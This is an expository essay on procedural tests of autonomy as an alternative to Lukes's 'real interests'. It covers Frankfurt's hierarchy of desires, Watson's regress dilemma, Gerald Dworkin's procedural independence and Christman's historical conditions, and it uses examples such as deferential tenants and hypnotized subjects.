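# Procedural tests of autonomy as an alternative to real interests

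## Power over what people want, and the problem of real interests

Procedural tests of autonomy are proposals in moral and political philosophy for deciding whether a preference is a person's own. A preference here is any attitude of favouring one thing over another, including the desires and values that move a person to act. The tests are based on how the preference formed, or on whether the person approves of it on reflection. They set no limit on what the preference is for, so a wish to enter a convent can pass and a wish to become a judge can fail.

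Procedural tests of autonomy matter to political theory because power can shape what people want. A tenant who resents the landlord but keeps quiet has a complaint that others could discover, while a tenant who grew up believing that landlords deserve deference has no complaint but may be no freer. Theorists who claim that the landlord dominates the second tenant need a standard other than the tenant's stated wishes. The best-known candidate is "real interests", meaning what is good for a person or what they would want if free of another's power. Procedural tests are a possible alternative to that standard.

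Steven Lukes, a British social theorist, made real interests central to the study of power in a short 1974 book, borrowing the term from Marxism. In *Power*, Lukes (2005) reprinted that text almost unaltered and added two chapters, correcting parts of it and defending the rest. The literary agency Georgina Capel lists a third edition from 2021 with two further chapters, and the 2026 edition has a new introduction.

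### Three dimensions of power

Lukes joined an argument among American political scientists about who runs American cities. In the 1950s, Robert Dahl of Yale had studied decisions in New Haven on urban redevelopment, schools and party nominations. He recorded who got their proposals adopted, who vetoed other people's proposals and who lost. Different people won on different issues, so Dahl concluded that no single elite ruled the city. Lukes calls Dahl's approach the one-dimensional view of power, in which one party exercises power by prevailing over another that openly wants something different.

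Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected that the powerful can also win by keeping a matter from coming to a decision. They found that the mayor and business leaders in Baltimore deflected black residents' demands by making appointments and setting up task forces before the demands could become politically dangerous. This control of the agenda is the second dimension of power. The residents still had grievances, though, which a researcher could find.

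In the third dimension of power, there is no grievance to find, because the powerful, or the institutions that serve them, shape what people believe and want so that they accept their place. Lukes suggests that this is "the supreme exercise of power". His clearest example comes from John Stuart Mill's 1869 essay on the position of Victorian women. Girls learned from their earliest years that a good woman submits and lives for others, and Mill thought husbands wanted "not a forced slave but a willing one". Nobody has to plan such a result. Lukes also counts inaction and unthinking routine as exercises of power, if those responsible could have found out the effects. A drug company that never checks whether its product is dangerous therefore has power over the people who take it, but cigarette makers had no such power over smokers before anyone suspected that smoking was harmful.

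In New Haven and Baltimore, the researchers could infer people's interests from what they asked for or complained about. The third dimension needs a different standard, because if power is suspected of shaping the wants themselves, what people say they want may be a product of that power. Lukes cites an example from the economist Amartya Sen. In 1944, a year after the Great Bengal Famine, the All-India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health asked widows and widowers about their health. The women were markedly worse off in health and nutrition, yet only 2.5 per cent of the widows described themselves as ill or in indifferent health, against 48.5 per cent of the widowers. A relief effort that measured hardship by complaints would have helped the men instead of the women. The survey does not establish whether somebody's power had produced the widows' resignation, but it does show how much people's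 contentment can differ from their actual condition.

Bachrach and Baratz wrote that where everyone seems to acquiesce, a researcher cannot establish whether the consensus is genuine, and they suggested handing the problem to a philosopher. Lukes thought this let the powerful off too easily. He pointed out that every claim that A has exercised power over B contains the counterfactual that B would have thought or acted differently but for A. In open conflict, the researcher can infer this from what B says B would rather do, but without conflict the researcher has to find other grounds for it.

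### Real interests and the charge of paternalism

In 1974 Lukes held that A exercises power over B when A affects B in a way contrary to B's interests. He later called this a mistake, because it defined domination rather than power in general, which is a capacity that its holder may never use and can also use to benefit others. Identifying power under the 1974 definition requires an account of interests, and Lukes paired each dimension of power with one. The liberal takes people's interests to be the policies they actually favour. The reformist adds wants that the political system has kept from being fully heard. The radical holds that people's wants may themselves be products of a system that works against them, and identifies their interests with what they would want if they were able to make the choice.

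That last formula concerns what people *would choose*. "Real interests" can also mean what *is good* for them, and by 2005 Lukes was using the term in both senses. He treats things such as health, shelter and adequate food as interests of the second kind whatever a person prefers, so someone who sets out to ruin their own health is still acting against their interests. The two senses can conflict. A devout believer who refuses life-saving treatment may be making the choice they would make if nobody had power over them, even though it will kill them. Lukes does not settle which sense should win. He argues that what counts as a real interest depends on what the researcher is trying to explain, and that no canonical list exists.

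Paternalism means interfering with a person, or overriding their judgement, for their own good, as a law that makes drivers wear seat belts does. The simplest form of the charge against real interests is that if they can differ from what people say they want, somebody else has to say what they are, and so gains a reason to overrule those people. Nelson Polsby, an ally of Dahl's, had made part of this complaint as early as 1963. He wrote that an analyst who assigns "real" interests to a social class can accuse the class of false consciousness whenever it disagrees with him. Polsby was worried mainly about evidence, since a theory that treats every disagreement as confirmation can never be shown to be wrong. The political worry is separate, and better evidence does not remove it, because a well-supported claim to know what is good for other people is, if anything, a more tempting reason to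 interfere than a weak one.

In an interview with Lukes published by IWM (2021), the Vienna institute for advanced study, the interviewer remarked that Lukes still defended both real interests and false consciousness, and now explained them as matters of the power to mislead. The legal philosopher Brian Leiter also uses the idea of real interests to reconstruct Marx's concept of ideology in *How Are Ideologies False?*. In his reconstruction, an ideological belief is false in the sense that it does not serve the interests of the people who hold it, and people can be wrong even about what is intrinsically in their interest.

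### Choice under relative autonomy

Lukes anticipated the charge and answered it in his 1974 essay. He asks whether A can exercise power over B in B's own real interests, and considers two replies. The first is that A can, but only until B recognises those interests, when the power relation ends. The second is that B has a real interest in autonomy, which nearly all control over an unwilling B violates. Lukes concedes that the first reply seems to offer "a paternalist licence for tyranny", while the second turns almost every kind of influence into power. The second attracts him, but he adopts the first and adds a safeguard. Identifying B's real interests is "not up to A, but to B", who must choose "under conditions of relative autonomy" and, in particular, independently of A's power. Democratic participation is his example of such conditions.

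This clause specifies the conditions under which B chooses, not what B has to choose. It is therefore a procedural idea, even though it belongs to the theory that procedural tests are supposed to replace.

Lukes also had a view about how to find out what people would choose, but his examples vary a good deal in how much they prove. In the best documented one, the political scientist Matthew Crenson compared two neighbouring steel cities in Indiana with similar populations and equally dirty air. East Chicago, which had several steel companies, acted against the pollution in 1949. Gary, which U.S. Steel had built and still dominated, waited until 1962. The company hardly had to do anything to delay action there. Its executives would agree that the air was terrible and then take no position. East Chicago's decision roughly indicates what Gary might have chosen if U.S. Steel had had less influence.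 Crenson also studied 51 cities, but Lukes admits that most of the correlations were low, between 0.20 and 0.40. The inference also assumes that steelworkers would not have lost their jobs if the air had been cleaned up. The larger problem is that we can believe people would rather not breathe polluted air without any theory of autonomous choice. The conclusion about Gary therefore rests on what the preference is for, and the clause about relative autonomy adds very little support.

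Caste in India is a harder case, because an outsider might well take the lower castes' acceptance of their rank for a sincere difference in values. Lukes looks at what people did when a way out appeared. At various times Untouchables converted to Islam, Christianity and Buddhism, religions that proclaimed equality, and in 1956 B. R. Ambedkar led a mass conversion to Buddhism. This evidence is much closer to what the clause requires, because people made these choices themselves after the pressure had eased. However, it is weaker evidence about those who stayed than about those who left, and Lukes himself warns that such evidence can never be conclusive. He also discusses women's groups in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh, whose members soon lost their respect for the traditions of deference they had grown up with. He cautions that this change of mind reveals their real interests only if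 no third party was pressing the new view on them.

That caution shows how much the clause leaves open. People always choose under some influence, and "relative" autonomy is a matter of degree, but the clause doesn't specify how much of A's power must be removed before B's choice counts, or whether other people's power must be removed too. Ted Benton, an early critic, objected that the observer ends up deciding this as well. In a note to the original essay, Lukes said that the argument now needed a sustained account of what autonomy is and what conditions it requires, but he did not supply one there. Philosophers working on personal autonomy have been trying to provide one ever since, mostly with other problems in mind.

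### The fox and the grapes

Circumstances can change what people want without anyone intending it. In *Sour grapes*, the Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster (1982) used the fable of the fox who cannot reach the grapes and declares them sour. He was arguing against utilitarians, who judge social arrangements by how well they satisfy people's wants. By that standard, shutting the fox out of the vineyard is no loss to him, since he thinks the grapes are sour, even though he thinks so only because he is shut out. Elster called this an adaptive preference, which is now the standard term for a preference that has shifted to fit the available options.

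Elster defined adaptive preferences narrowly, in a way that matters for procedural tests. He excluded changes of mind that come from experience, and also the deliberate training to want less that Stoics and Buddhists recommend. That left only the adjustments people make without realizing it. A Stoic and the fox in the fable may end up with the same indifference to grapes, but Elster would call only the Stoic's autonomous, because of how each came to be indifferent.

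Elster also doubted that rulers could bring about this kind of resignation on purpose. He argued that some states of mind arise only as by-products of other things and can't be produced deliberately. Lukes replies that Elster never shows resignation to be such a state, and that power can shape desires without anyone intending it to. Lukes is more convincing here, since Mill describes Victorians deliberately raising their daughters to submit willingly, and largely succeeding. But the fox adapts its preferences without anyone having power over it, so an adaptive preference does not by itself prove domination. A theorist who infers domination from such a preference also has to show whose power was at work.

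### The procedural proposal

Philosophers disagree about whether autonomy depends on the content of a person's values. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy*, a procedural, or content-neutral, account holds that an action is autonomous if the agent has endorsed it through critical reflection, whatever the agent takes to be good. A substantive account also requires certain values, a certain regard for oneself, or certain social conditions. The two accounts can differ over a wife who gladly defers to her husband in everything. A substantive theorist may hold that she values herself too little to be autonomous, while a procedural theorist would need to know whether she has endorsed her deference through critical reflection.

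Procedural theorists disagree about how to judge whether a deferential person is autonomous. On a present-state account, her autonomy depends only on her mind as it is now, and in particular on whether she approves of her own deference. On a historical account, it also depends on how she came to be deferential. The two accounts can lead to different conclusions when someone has tampered with a person's mind. Suppose a hypnotist implants both a desire and the approval of that desire. On a present-state account, the victim is as autonomous as anybody else with the same attitudes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this result pushed some philosophers towards historical accounts.

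The procedural proposal for Lukes's problem is to treat a preference as suspect if it formed in a way that bypassed the person's capacity to assess it, or if the person would not endorse it on reflection. Applying this test does not require deciding what is good for that person.

A procedural test of autonomy may not be able to replace real interests. Lukes wanted to say how domination harms people, and showing that a preference was formed badly does not establish what they would have wanted instead. The test may also fail to avoid paternalism, since an official who may no longer tell people what is good for them might still tell them that their wishes do not count because of where those wishes came from. It might also be possible to manufacture the endorsement that the test requires. Mill described husbands who wanted their wives to obey gladly. If an upbringing can instil obedience, it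 can perhaps instil the gladness too, and a woman might then pass the test because the power over her had been so effective.

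## Endorsement by higher-order desires: Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin

Most procedural tests descend from "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person", which the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt published in 1971, three years before Lukes's book. Gary Watson (1982) reprinted it in *Free Will* alongside his own critical reply. Frankfurt was asking what makes a person's will free, a question that had nothing to do with politics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*, he did not offer his answer as an account of autonomy, but later writers adopted it as one. This change of purpose matters because a good theory of when people act freely, and so are responsible for what they do, may be a poor theory of when somebody else has power over them.

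### Frankfurt's hierarchy of desires

Frankfurt starts with first-order desires, which are desires to do or not to do something. A person can have many at once, including some that conflict and some they are unaware of. Frankfurt reserves the word "will" for a first-order desire that moves someone to act, or would move them if they acted. If someone wants both to finish a job and to watch television, and watches television, only the desire to watch television is their will.

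People also have second-order desires, which are desires about their desires, such as wanting not to want a cigarette. Frankfurt gives the example of a physician who treats drug addicts and thinks he would help them better if he knew how the craving felt. The physician wants to want the drug, but he has no wish to take it and might sensibly arrange things so that he couldn't. By contrast, a man who sits down at his desk may want his desire to concentrate on his work to be the one that moves him. He wants that desire to be his will, which Frankfurt calls a second-order volition. Frankfurt holds that only a creature with such volitions is a person.

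Frankfurt compares three addicts who have the same physiological condition and who will all inevitably take the drug. The unwilling addict hates his addiction and struggles against it. He wants both to take the drug and to refrain, and his second-order volition is that the desire to refrain should win. When he gives in, he can say without contradiction that a force other than his own moved him, even though the desire was his. The willing addict is delighted with his condition and would try to revive the craving if it began to fade. The third addict is a "wanton", Frankfurt's term for a creature with no second-order volitions. He may be torn between wanting the drug and wanting to refrain, and he may reason cleverly about how to get it, but he doesn't care which desire moves him. Frankfurt counts animals and very young children as wantons, and thinks that adults act wantonly some of the time.

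None of these addicts has free will in Frankfurt's sense, which requires that a person could have made a different desire his will. The willing addict would take the drug whether or not he wanted the craving to move him. Frankfurt nevertheless holds that the addict takes it "freely and of his own free will", because he has made the craving his own by wanting to act on it. Writers on autonomy mostly adopted this weaker idea of acting on a desire that one endorses. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary of the hierarchical model, a person is autonomous in doing something if he endorses his first-order desire to do it through a second-order volition. Frankfurt calls such endorsement "identification".

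### The case for the hierarchy

The moral philosopher T. M. Scanlon recalls in *Reasons and Passions* that the 1971 essay struck him as quite novel and yet obviously true. The essay is persuasive because it can distinguish between addicts who all take the drug and crave it equally. They differ in what they want their wills to be, and this separates the man in the grip of something alien from the man doing as he pleases. The hierarchy of desires also explains how a person's own desire can be an obstacle to him, which is puzzling if freedom just means doing what one wants.

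The test also leaves the judgement to the addict. Frankfurt lets people form a second-order volition on any grounds, even capriciously, and it need not be a moral verdict on the first-order desire. An observer who applies the test therefore doesn't have to decide whether drugs are bad for people. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the early hierarchical theories bear on paternalism because they gave a reason to protect a choice that accords with someone's considered values, however foolish it looks to others, and much less reason to protect a weak-willed choice that the person would rather not be making.

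We can even use the hierarchy to identify some cases of the power that interested Lukes. Suppose a tenant grew up believing that landlords deserve deference, and she now craves her landlord's approval but wishes she didn't. She doesn't complain about the rent, so a researcher who recorded only her demands might conclude that she was content. But she could tell anyone who asked the right question that she objects to one of her own desires, so we don't need a theory of real interests to see that something is wrong. She can object because her upbringing shaped her first-order desires but not her second-order desires, and cases in which it shaped both are harder.

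### The regress dilemma

Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, asked why second-order volitions should speak for the person when they are only desires themselves. His objection amounts to a dilemma that rests on three premises:

1. A desire is a person's own, in the sense that matters for autonomy, only if the person endorses it.
2. To endorse a desire is to have a higher-order volition in its favour.
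3. A higher-order volition can make another desire the person's own only if it is the person's own already.

Suppose a woman wants to defer to her husband and has a second-order volition that this desire should move her. By the third premise, her volition makes the deference her own only if the volition is also hers. By the other two, it is hers only if she has a third-order volition in its favour, and the same question arises about that one. If the series goes on for ever, she needs infinitely many desires, which nobody has. If it stops, the top volition is not endorsed by any other, so it fails the theory's own test and cannot make the desires below it hers. Frankfurt could exempt the top volition from the test, but he would then have to explain what gives it authority, other than the hierarchy.

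Watson used Frankfurt's own concept of the wanton to make the point. A person might have several second-order volitions and not care which of them won. Adding them to a conflict between desires would only "increase the number of contenders".

Marilyn Friedman raised a related objection in 1986. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she argued that hierarchical theorists beg the question by assuming an uncaused "true self" at the top of the hierarchy. If people's highest-order desires also came from parents, schools and churches, their rank is no reason to trust them more than the desires below them. A wife's restlessness may be better evidence of what she wants than her settled conviction that good wives are not restless. Friedman proposed instead that desires of different orders should be integrated with one another, with none taking priority. Her proposal answers the objection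 about rank but does less to address upbringing, since a person's desires may fit together precisely because somebody shaped all of them.

Frankfurt's defenders do best to attack the third premise. Some things confer authority without first receiving it from something of the same kind. A referee can rule a ball out without a second referee's approval. But the referee's authority comes from the rules of the game, and we would need to know what gives second-order volitions theirs. The philosopher David Copp offers part of an answer in *Autonomy and the Social Construction of Values*. He argues that a child does not autonomously choose her values, but that this does not undermine her autonomy, because socialization makes her capable of autonomy in the first place. He must be right that some unendorsed starting points are harmless, or nobody would be autonomous. But Mill's Victorian girls did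 not choose their starting points either, and Copp's argument does not establish whether theirs were harmless.

Watson's own solution was to replace higher-order desires with values. He distinguished wanting something from thinking it good, using the example of a squash player who is suffering a humiliating defeat and wants to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet, but sees no value in doing so. On his view, people act freely when their values move them. Their values are the principles and ends they would put forward, in a cool moment and without deceiving themselves, as defining a good and defensible life. This gives Watson a better place to stop the regress than Frankfurt had. People can disown any one value from the standpoint of their others, but they cannot disown all of them at once, because they would have no standpoint left from which to do it.

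Watson also saw that upbringing can leave people with desires that are not values. Somebody who learned as a child that divorce is always wrong may still recoil from it after concluding that nothing justifies staying married. This distinction identifies the effects of upbringing in people who have outgrown what they were taught, but not in people whose upbringing also formed their judgement. In the introduction to his 1982 anthology, Watson objected to Frankfurt that the citizens of *Brave New World*, Aldous Huxley's novel about a society that conditions its members to love their stations, might have effective second-order volitions. He conceded in a footnote that the point applied equally to his own essay.

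Frankfurt never accepted that value judgements should replace desires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy* quote his later remark about being a parent. If he somehow concluded that it was not desirable to seek his children's well-being, he suspected that he would go on loving them anyway, and he denied that this would make the love alien to him. In lectures he gave in 2004, Frankfurt (2005) named both love and reason as sources of decisive motives. The parent is a good example against Watson, since it would be odd to call the parent unfree. But it commits Frankfurt to explaining ownership without appealing to good reasons, which makes the regress harder for him to stop.

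### Commitment, wholeheartedness and satisfaction

Frankfurt anticipated this regress. He wrote in 1971 that only common sense and perhaps "a saving fatigue" prevent people from demanding one endorsement after another. He argued that a person can end the series by committing decisively to a desire, because such a commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders. A man who wants without reservation to be moved by his desire to work has already decided that no further question remains. Watson thought this reply was either lame or self-defeating. If the commitment is only a refusal to go on asking, it is arbitrary. If it is something more, then the commitment, rather than the hierarchy of desires, makes a desire the person's own. Watson added that people can commit themselves directly to a course of action and usually do, since they ask what is most worth doing before they ask which of their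 desires should move them.

Frankfurt returned to the charge of arbitrariness in "Identification and Wholeheartedness" (1987). He compared making a commitment to checking a sum. One can always check again, but stopping is not arbitrary once one is confident of the answer and sees no reason to think another check would change it. Similarly, the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, a commitment is decisive when a person makes it without reservation and feels no reason to keep deliberating. Frankfurt accepted that such a person, like anyone who deliberates, might be mistaken.

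The comparison with checking a sum explains why it can make sense, from the person's own point of view, to stop checking. However, confidence in a sum is some evidence that it is correct, because sums have right answers and checking tends to expose errors. If the same upbringing gave somebody both a desire and the standards for checking it, every further check will confirm the desire, and the resulting confidence is not evidence that the desire is their own.

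Wholeheartedness also produces odd rankings when power has shaped what people want. Edwina Barvosa-Carter, whose objection the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes, points out that ambivalence is often inescapable for people of mixed race who have inherited conflicting traditions, and Marina Oshana argues similarly about life in a racist society. Anyone who has begun to doubt what they were taught is ambivalent in a similar way. A tenant may half believe that landlords deserve deference and half suspect that this belief suits the landlord, while her neighbour has never doubted it. By Frankfurt's standard, the wholehearted neighbour's deference is fully her own and the divided tenant's is not, although the tenant seems to be the one who has started to think for herself.

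In "The Faintest Passion", an address published in 1992, Frankfurt tried again, this time without requiring an act of commitment. *Desires and Beliefs* (2014) states the resulting condition. A desire is a person's own if she has a higher-order desire that it should lead her to act, and if she is satisfied with that higher-order desire, meaning that she has no aversion to it at a still higher level. This stops the regress, because she needs no further desire in order to lack an aversion. Frankfurt added that she must have some understanding of her own state of mind and, with that understanding, no interest in changing it.

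This is Frankfurt's most successful reply to Watson, but the least useful for Lukes's problem. People lack objections for many reasons, including exhaustion, depression and a well-founded belief that objecting is pointless. Some of the Bengali widows who did not call themselves ill may have understood their own resignation perfectly well and had no interest in changing it. Treating the absence of an objection as the mark of a person's own desire assumes that acquiescence is genuine, which Bachrach and Baratz could not establish.

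### Whether the origin of a desire matters

Frankfurt deliberately left the origin of a desire out of these replies. In 1971 he had written that someone else might be responsible for a person's having free will. In a footnote he imagined that another person had deliberately made the willing addict an addict, and held that both might then be fully responsible for his taking the drug. He compared them to two people who flick separate switches at the same moment, when either switch would have turned on the light. Each is fully but not solely responsible for the light. In a 2002 reply to the philosopher John Martin Fischer, he wrote more bluntly that if people are wholeheartedly behind what they want, how they got that way does not affect their moral responsibility. He held that even if a manipulator had given someone an entirely new character, that person would be responsible for what they went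 on to do.

Everyone's character comes from causes outside their control, such as genes, parents and luck, so Frankfurt could not see why it should matter whether those causes were natural forces or another person's designs. Two people might be in exactly the same state of mind, one through an ordinary childhood and the other through manipulation. Anyone who calls only the first person free has to point to some difference between them, and they do not differ in how they now think, feel or decide.

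The usual objection to Frankfurt's account is the case of the hypnotist. In its strongest form, a landlord hires a hypnotist to give a tenant both a desire to pay double rent and a second-order volition that this desire should move her. She would have rejected the idea the day before, but now she is wholehearted about it and has no objection at any higher level. On Frankfurt's account, her desire to pay is as much her own as any desire could be. Most people will feel that the landlord is governing her, but nothing in her present state of mind explains why they feel this.

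One defence of Frankfurt is that the tenant would not go on endorsing a crudely implanted desire. A desire to pay double would clash with her other aims, such as feeding her children, and she would soon have reservations. To keep her wholehearted, the hypnotist would have to change much else about her. This is probably true, but Mill was describing a thorough reshaping of someone's aims, carried out slowly and from childhood. The defence therefore answers the case of the hypnotist but not that of the Victorian parents.

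Separating responsibility from power is more promising. Frankfurt holds the manipulator fully responsible as well, so he can condemn the landlord and consistently say that the landlord has power over a tenant who acts of her own free will. He may be right about responsibility. But then the hypnosis is the only reason to say that the landlord has power, and the tenant's endorsement is no evidence that the landlord lacks it.

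### Gerald Dworkin's two conditions

Gerald Dworkin (not the legal theorist Ronald Dworkin) developed a hierarchical theory in the same decade. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued in 1976 that a person who identifies with his motives still lacks autonomy if other people have decisively influenced the identification in a way that stops it from being his own choice. He defined autonomy as authenticity plus procedural independence. Samantha Vice (1999) explains in *Personal Autonomy* that authenticity requires people to identify with their beliefs, desires and values after critical reflection. Procedural independence requires that nothing has influenced this identification so as to make it "in some way alien to the individual". In *The Concept of Autonomy* (1981), Dworkin likewise held that identification must itself satisfy procedural constraints.

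The hypnotized tenant may meet the condition of authenticity, but she lacks procedural independence, so she is not autonomous, which is the answer most people want. Frankfurt looks only at a person's present state of mind, while Dworkin also looks at what influenced the person's reflection. Dworkin does not require the first-order desire to be free of such influence. If a boy's parents bribed him into liking opera, his taste can still be autonomous in adult life, provided nobody has tampered with the reflection by which he now approves of it.

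*Disputing Autonomy* (2008) treats the theories of Frankfurt and Dworkin as two responses to the regress. Frankfurt stops it with a special structure in the mind, and Dworkin with a special kind of process. Dworkin accepts that nothing endorses the highest-order volition, and holds that its authority comes from the conditions in which the person formed it. This makes his theory much better suited to the study of power, because power can affect the conditions in which people reflect. It also makes his theory depend on what procedural independence is.

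### From endorsement to a capacity

In *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988), Dworkin dropped the requirement that people actually identify with their desires. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his new requirements included the capacity to ask whether one identifies with them. He also required some ability to change one's preferences and to act on them.

The revision removes a weakness in the older formula. An unwilling addict can end his inner conflict by beating the craving or by ceasing to mind it. In the second case he becomes a willing addict and takes the drug of his own free will, although he has only given up. Like Elster's fox, he has adjusted his opinion to what he can manage. Under the 1988 account, his problem is that he cannot alter the craving or keep it from moving him to act, and accepting it does not restore that ability. Dworkin in effect returned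 to the stronger idea in Frankfurt's essay, that a person with free will could have made a different desire his will.

The capacity belongs to a person, but a critic of domination usually wants to assess a particular preference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* cites Dworkin for the view that autonomy is global, meaning that it describes a person's state rather than particular acts. The entry also describes a local use of the word, in which an addicted smoker is an autonomous person who lacks control over one activity. Lukes's problem requires the local use, because the claim is that the tenant's deference is suspect, not that she is incapable of running her life.

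Worse, a person can have the capacity and never apply it to the preference in question. The deferential tenant may think hard about her job, marriage and religion, and change her mind about all of them, but it may never have occurred to her to think about landlords. Nobody has damaged her ability to reflect, so she appears to pass the 1988 test, even though some of the most effective power works by keeping such questions from arising. Her deference would have failed under the older formula, since she never reflected on it and so never identified with it. But that formula is too strict to be of much use here, because most people have never critically reflected on most of what they want.

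### Choosing to obey

Both versions of Dworkin's theory allow people to choose autonomously to live under someone else's orders. He distinguished procedural independence from substantive independence, which means making one's own decisions. A novice who enters a convent gives up much of her substantive independence, because her superiors will decide when she gets up and what work she does. On a procedural theory, she is still autonomous if she chose that life on reflection and nobody subverted the reflection, even though she chose obedience. Dworkin's example from literature is Odysseus, who has his sailors tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore whatever he orders once he hears the Sirens. The ropes take away his liberty but put into effect his own view about which of his desires should move him.

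Dworkin argued that autonomy would be a poor ideal if it required substantive independence, because it would conflict with loyalty, commitment and love. Someone who keeps a promise, or stays home to look after a sick parent, lets another person's needs determine what they do. If that is compatible with autonomy, the nun's vow cannot be ruled incompatible with it merely because the vow determines more of what she does.

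It is less clear how long such a choice remains valid. Mary Barbara Walsh, in *Substantive or Procedural Autonomy*, asks how a concept of choice can explain the choice not to choose, and argues for content-neutral conditions that cover an agent's past, present and future. The versions of Dworkin's theory differ on this. On the 1988 account, a nun who could still reconsider her vows is autonomous in keeping them. Someone who joined a sect freely but has since lost the ability to question it was autonomous when she joined but no longer is. Under the older formula, the sect member may identify with her obedience indefinitely, and whether she is autonomous depends on whether life in the sect has subverted her reflection.

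Many critics doubt that people who learned to obey in an oppressive setting can obey autonomously, whatever procedure they went through. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that people in diverse societies disagree deeply about the value of such lives, and that the victims these critics have in mind may well fail the procedural conditions anyway. This reply depends on a good account of what those conditions exclude.

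### Which influences subvert reflection

Dworkin knew this was the unfinished part of his theory. He named hypnotic suggestion, manipulation, coercive persuasion and subliminal influence as examples of what procedural independence rules out. He said the theory needed a principled way to distinguish influences that subvert people's critical faculties from those that improve them.

A list of forbidden influences would be ad hoc in this way. It would settle the cases that everyone already agrees about and give no guidance on others, such as advertising, religious schooling or a company town in which nobody mentions the smoke. Two of Dworkin's examples, manipulation and coercive persuasion, are terms that already imply something is wrong with the influence. The upbringing that Mill described is also not obviously a case of anything on the list. The girls' parents taught, praised and corrected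 them, which is also how parents teach children to read and to tell the truth.

Dworkin's early essays try to define when a choice is a person's own, but the definitions are flawed. The 1981 definition is nearly circular. Under it, a choice is not a person's own if something made the identification alien to them, and "alien" here can hardly mean anything except "not their own". Under the 1976 definition, an influence disqualifies a choice if "we are not prepared to think of it as his own choice". The result then depends on what observers are prepared to think, and observers who grew up with the same customs as the person may be prepared to think almost anything. Benton's complaint about Lukes's clause, that the observer ends up deciding, applies here too.

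An influence might instead violate procedural independence if it wrongs the person, for example by deceiving or threatening them. This standard avoids circularity without merely listing influences, and it matches many people's reactions fairly well. *Disputing Autonomy* goes some way in this direction, arguing that the hierarchical theories fail because they treat autonomy as a metaphysical matter when it is really a normative and practical one. But the standard would be of little use to a critic of domination who wants to show that the Victorian upbringing was wrong because it left women's preferences less than fully their own. If the preferences count as less than their own only because the upbringing was wrong, the critic has to prove the wrong first, and somebody who thinks that parents are entitled to raise obedient daughters will not accept that it was wrong. The critic would then again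 need a view of what is good for people, or what others owe them, to say which influences violate procedural independence.

That leaves the effect of an influence on the person's capacities. The philosopher Bernard Berofsky, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, observed that psychologists and psychiatrists of many schools recognize inner states that undermine autonomy by persisting in a way that shields them from experience and new information. This suggests a test that requires neither a list nor a verdict on the parents. We could ask whether the tenant's deference would weaken if she learned that tenants in the next town bargain with their landlords and come to no harm. If nothing she could learn would weaken it, something has prevented her reflection from affecting it. In principle, a researcher could investigate this.

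This is the best available answer, but it has problems. In Frankfurt's example, parents' love for their children also resists new information, so resistance alone cannot show that an attitude has been subverted. The obvious fix is to ask whether the attitude responds *properly* to reasons, but someone then has to decide which responses are proper. Susan Wolf's theory of responsible agency, as the encyclopedia describes it, requires the ability to revise one's values by recognizing "the True and the Good", which is the kind of limit on content that procedural tests were meant to avoid. A weaker requirement, that people be able to take in new information and weigh it somehow, avoids such a limit, but a clever indoctrinator could meet it by controlling what the victim hears while leaving her reasoning intact. Vice concludes that some people satisfy both of Dworkin's conditions and are clearly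 not autonomous. Even if she is right, Dworkin identified what a better theory must describe, which is how an influence changes a person's attitudes and whether it works through her capacity to assess them or bypasses it.

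## How the preference came about: Christman and Mele

Dworkin asked whether anything had interfered with a person's reflection, but he said little about how the preference itself arose. John Christman, an American political philosopher, made that the main question. In *Autonomy and Personal History*, Christman (1991) starts from the fact that outside influences shape everyone. A preference can't be suspect merely because it has outside causes, so we need a way to tell which causes matter. He proposed asking what the person thinks of the process that produced the preference, or would think of it if they paid attention to it.

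### The conditions of 1991

Alfred Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes Christman's conditions before criticising them. A person is autonomous with respect to a desire if:

1. they did not resist the desire's development while paying attention to it, or would not have resisted if they had paid attention;
2. the lack of resistance, actual or hypothetical, is not due to anything that inhibits self-reflection;
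3. the reflection is minimally rational and free of self-deception.

Christman uses "desire" broadly, for values and motives as well as appetites, so the conditions can cover a tenant's deference to her landlord. Suppose she learned it at a village school that the landlord paid for, where the teacher praised respectful children and punished cheeky ones. If she noticed at fourteen what the school was doing and didn't mind, she meets the condition about resistance. If she never noticed, the condition depends on how she would have reacted if she had. She meets it if she would have thought the lessons sensible. If she would have been furious and started answering back, her deference is not autonomous, even though she has never doubted it.

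If she would not have resisted, we have to ask why. If she had seen the landlord evict her uncle for complaining, she might have been too frightened to follow the thought through, and then her lack of resistance would not count towards passing the test. She passes if she would have considered the matter calmly and found nothing wrong.

Christman requires very little rationality. A person's beliefs must not contradict each other in ways she could easily notice, and her preferences must be transitive, so that if she prefers A to B and B to C, she also prefers A to C. Her beliefs don't have to be true, so she can pass even if she thinks landlords are wiser than other people. She fails if she believes that her landlord never raises a rent unless he needs to, knows that he raised hers when he didn't need to, and deliberately avoids putting the two thoughts together.

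Christman considered requiring objectively good reasons for the desire, but rejected the idea because he thought it would separate autonomy from what people actually decide. He also refused to name any process that always destroys autonomy. For any such process, he said, he could imagine someone who autonomously wanted their choices formed that way. A smoker who pays a hypnotist to give her a distaste for tobacco is one example. Her hypnotist may use the same technique as one hired by a landlord, but she wants the result, while the landlord's victim would have resisted it.

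Christman also uses these conditions to stop the regress of endorsements. *Autonomy beyond Voluntarism* (2000) quotes his view that the regress threatens "[a]ny account of rational action" on which people must accept the desires that move them, since each acceptance seems to need another. His own conditions require no acceptance. Failing to resist something is not a further desire, so there is no question of whether the person has endorsed it. The tenant's reflection must be calm and consistent, but that is a fact about how her mind was working, and she does not have to approve of it.

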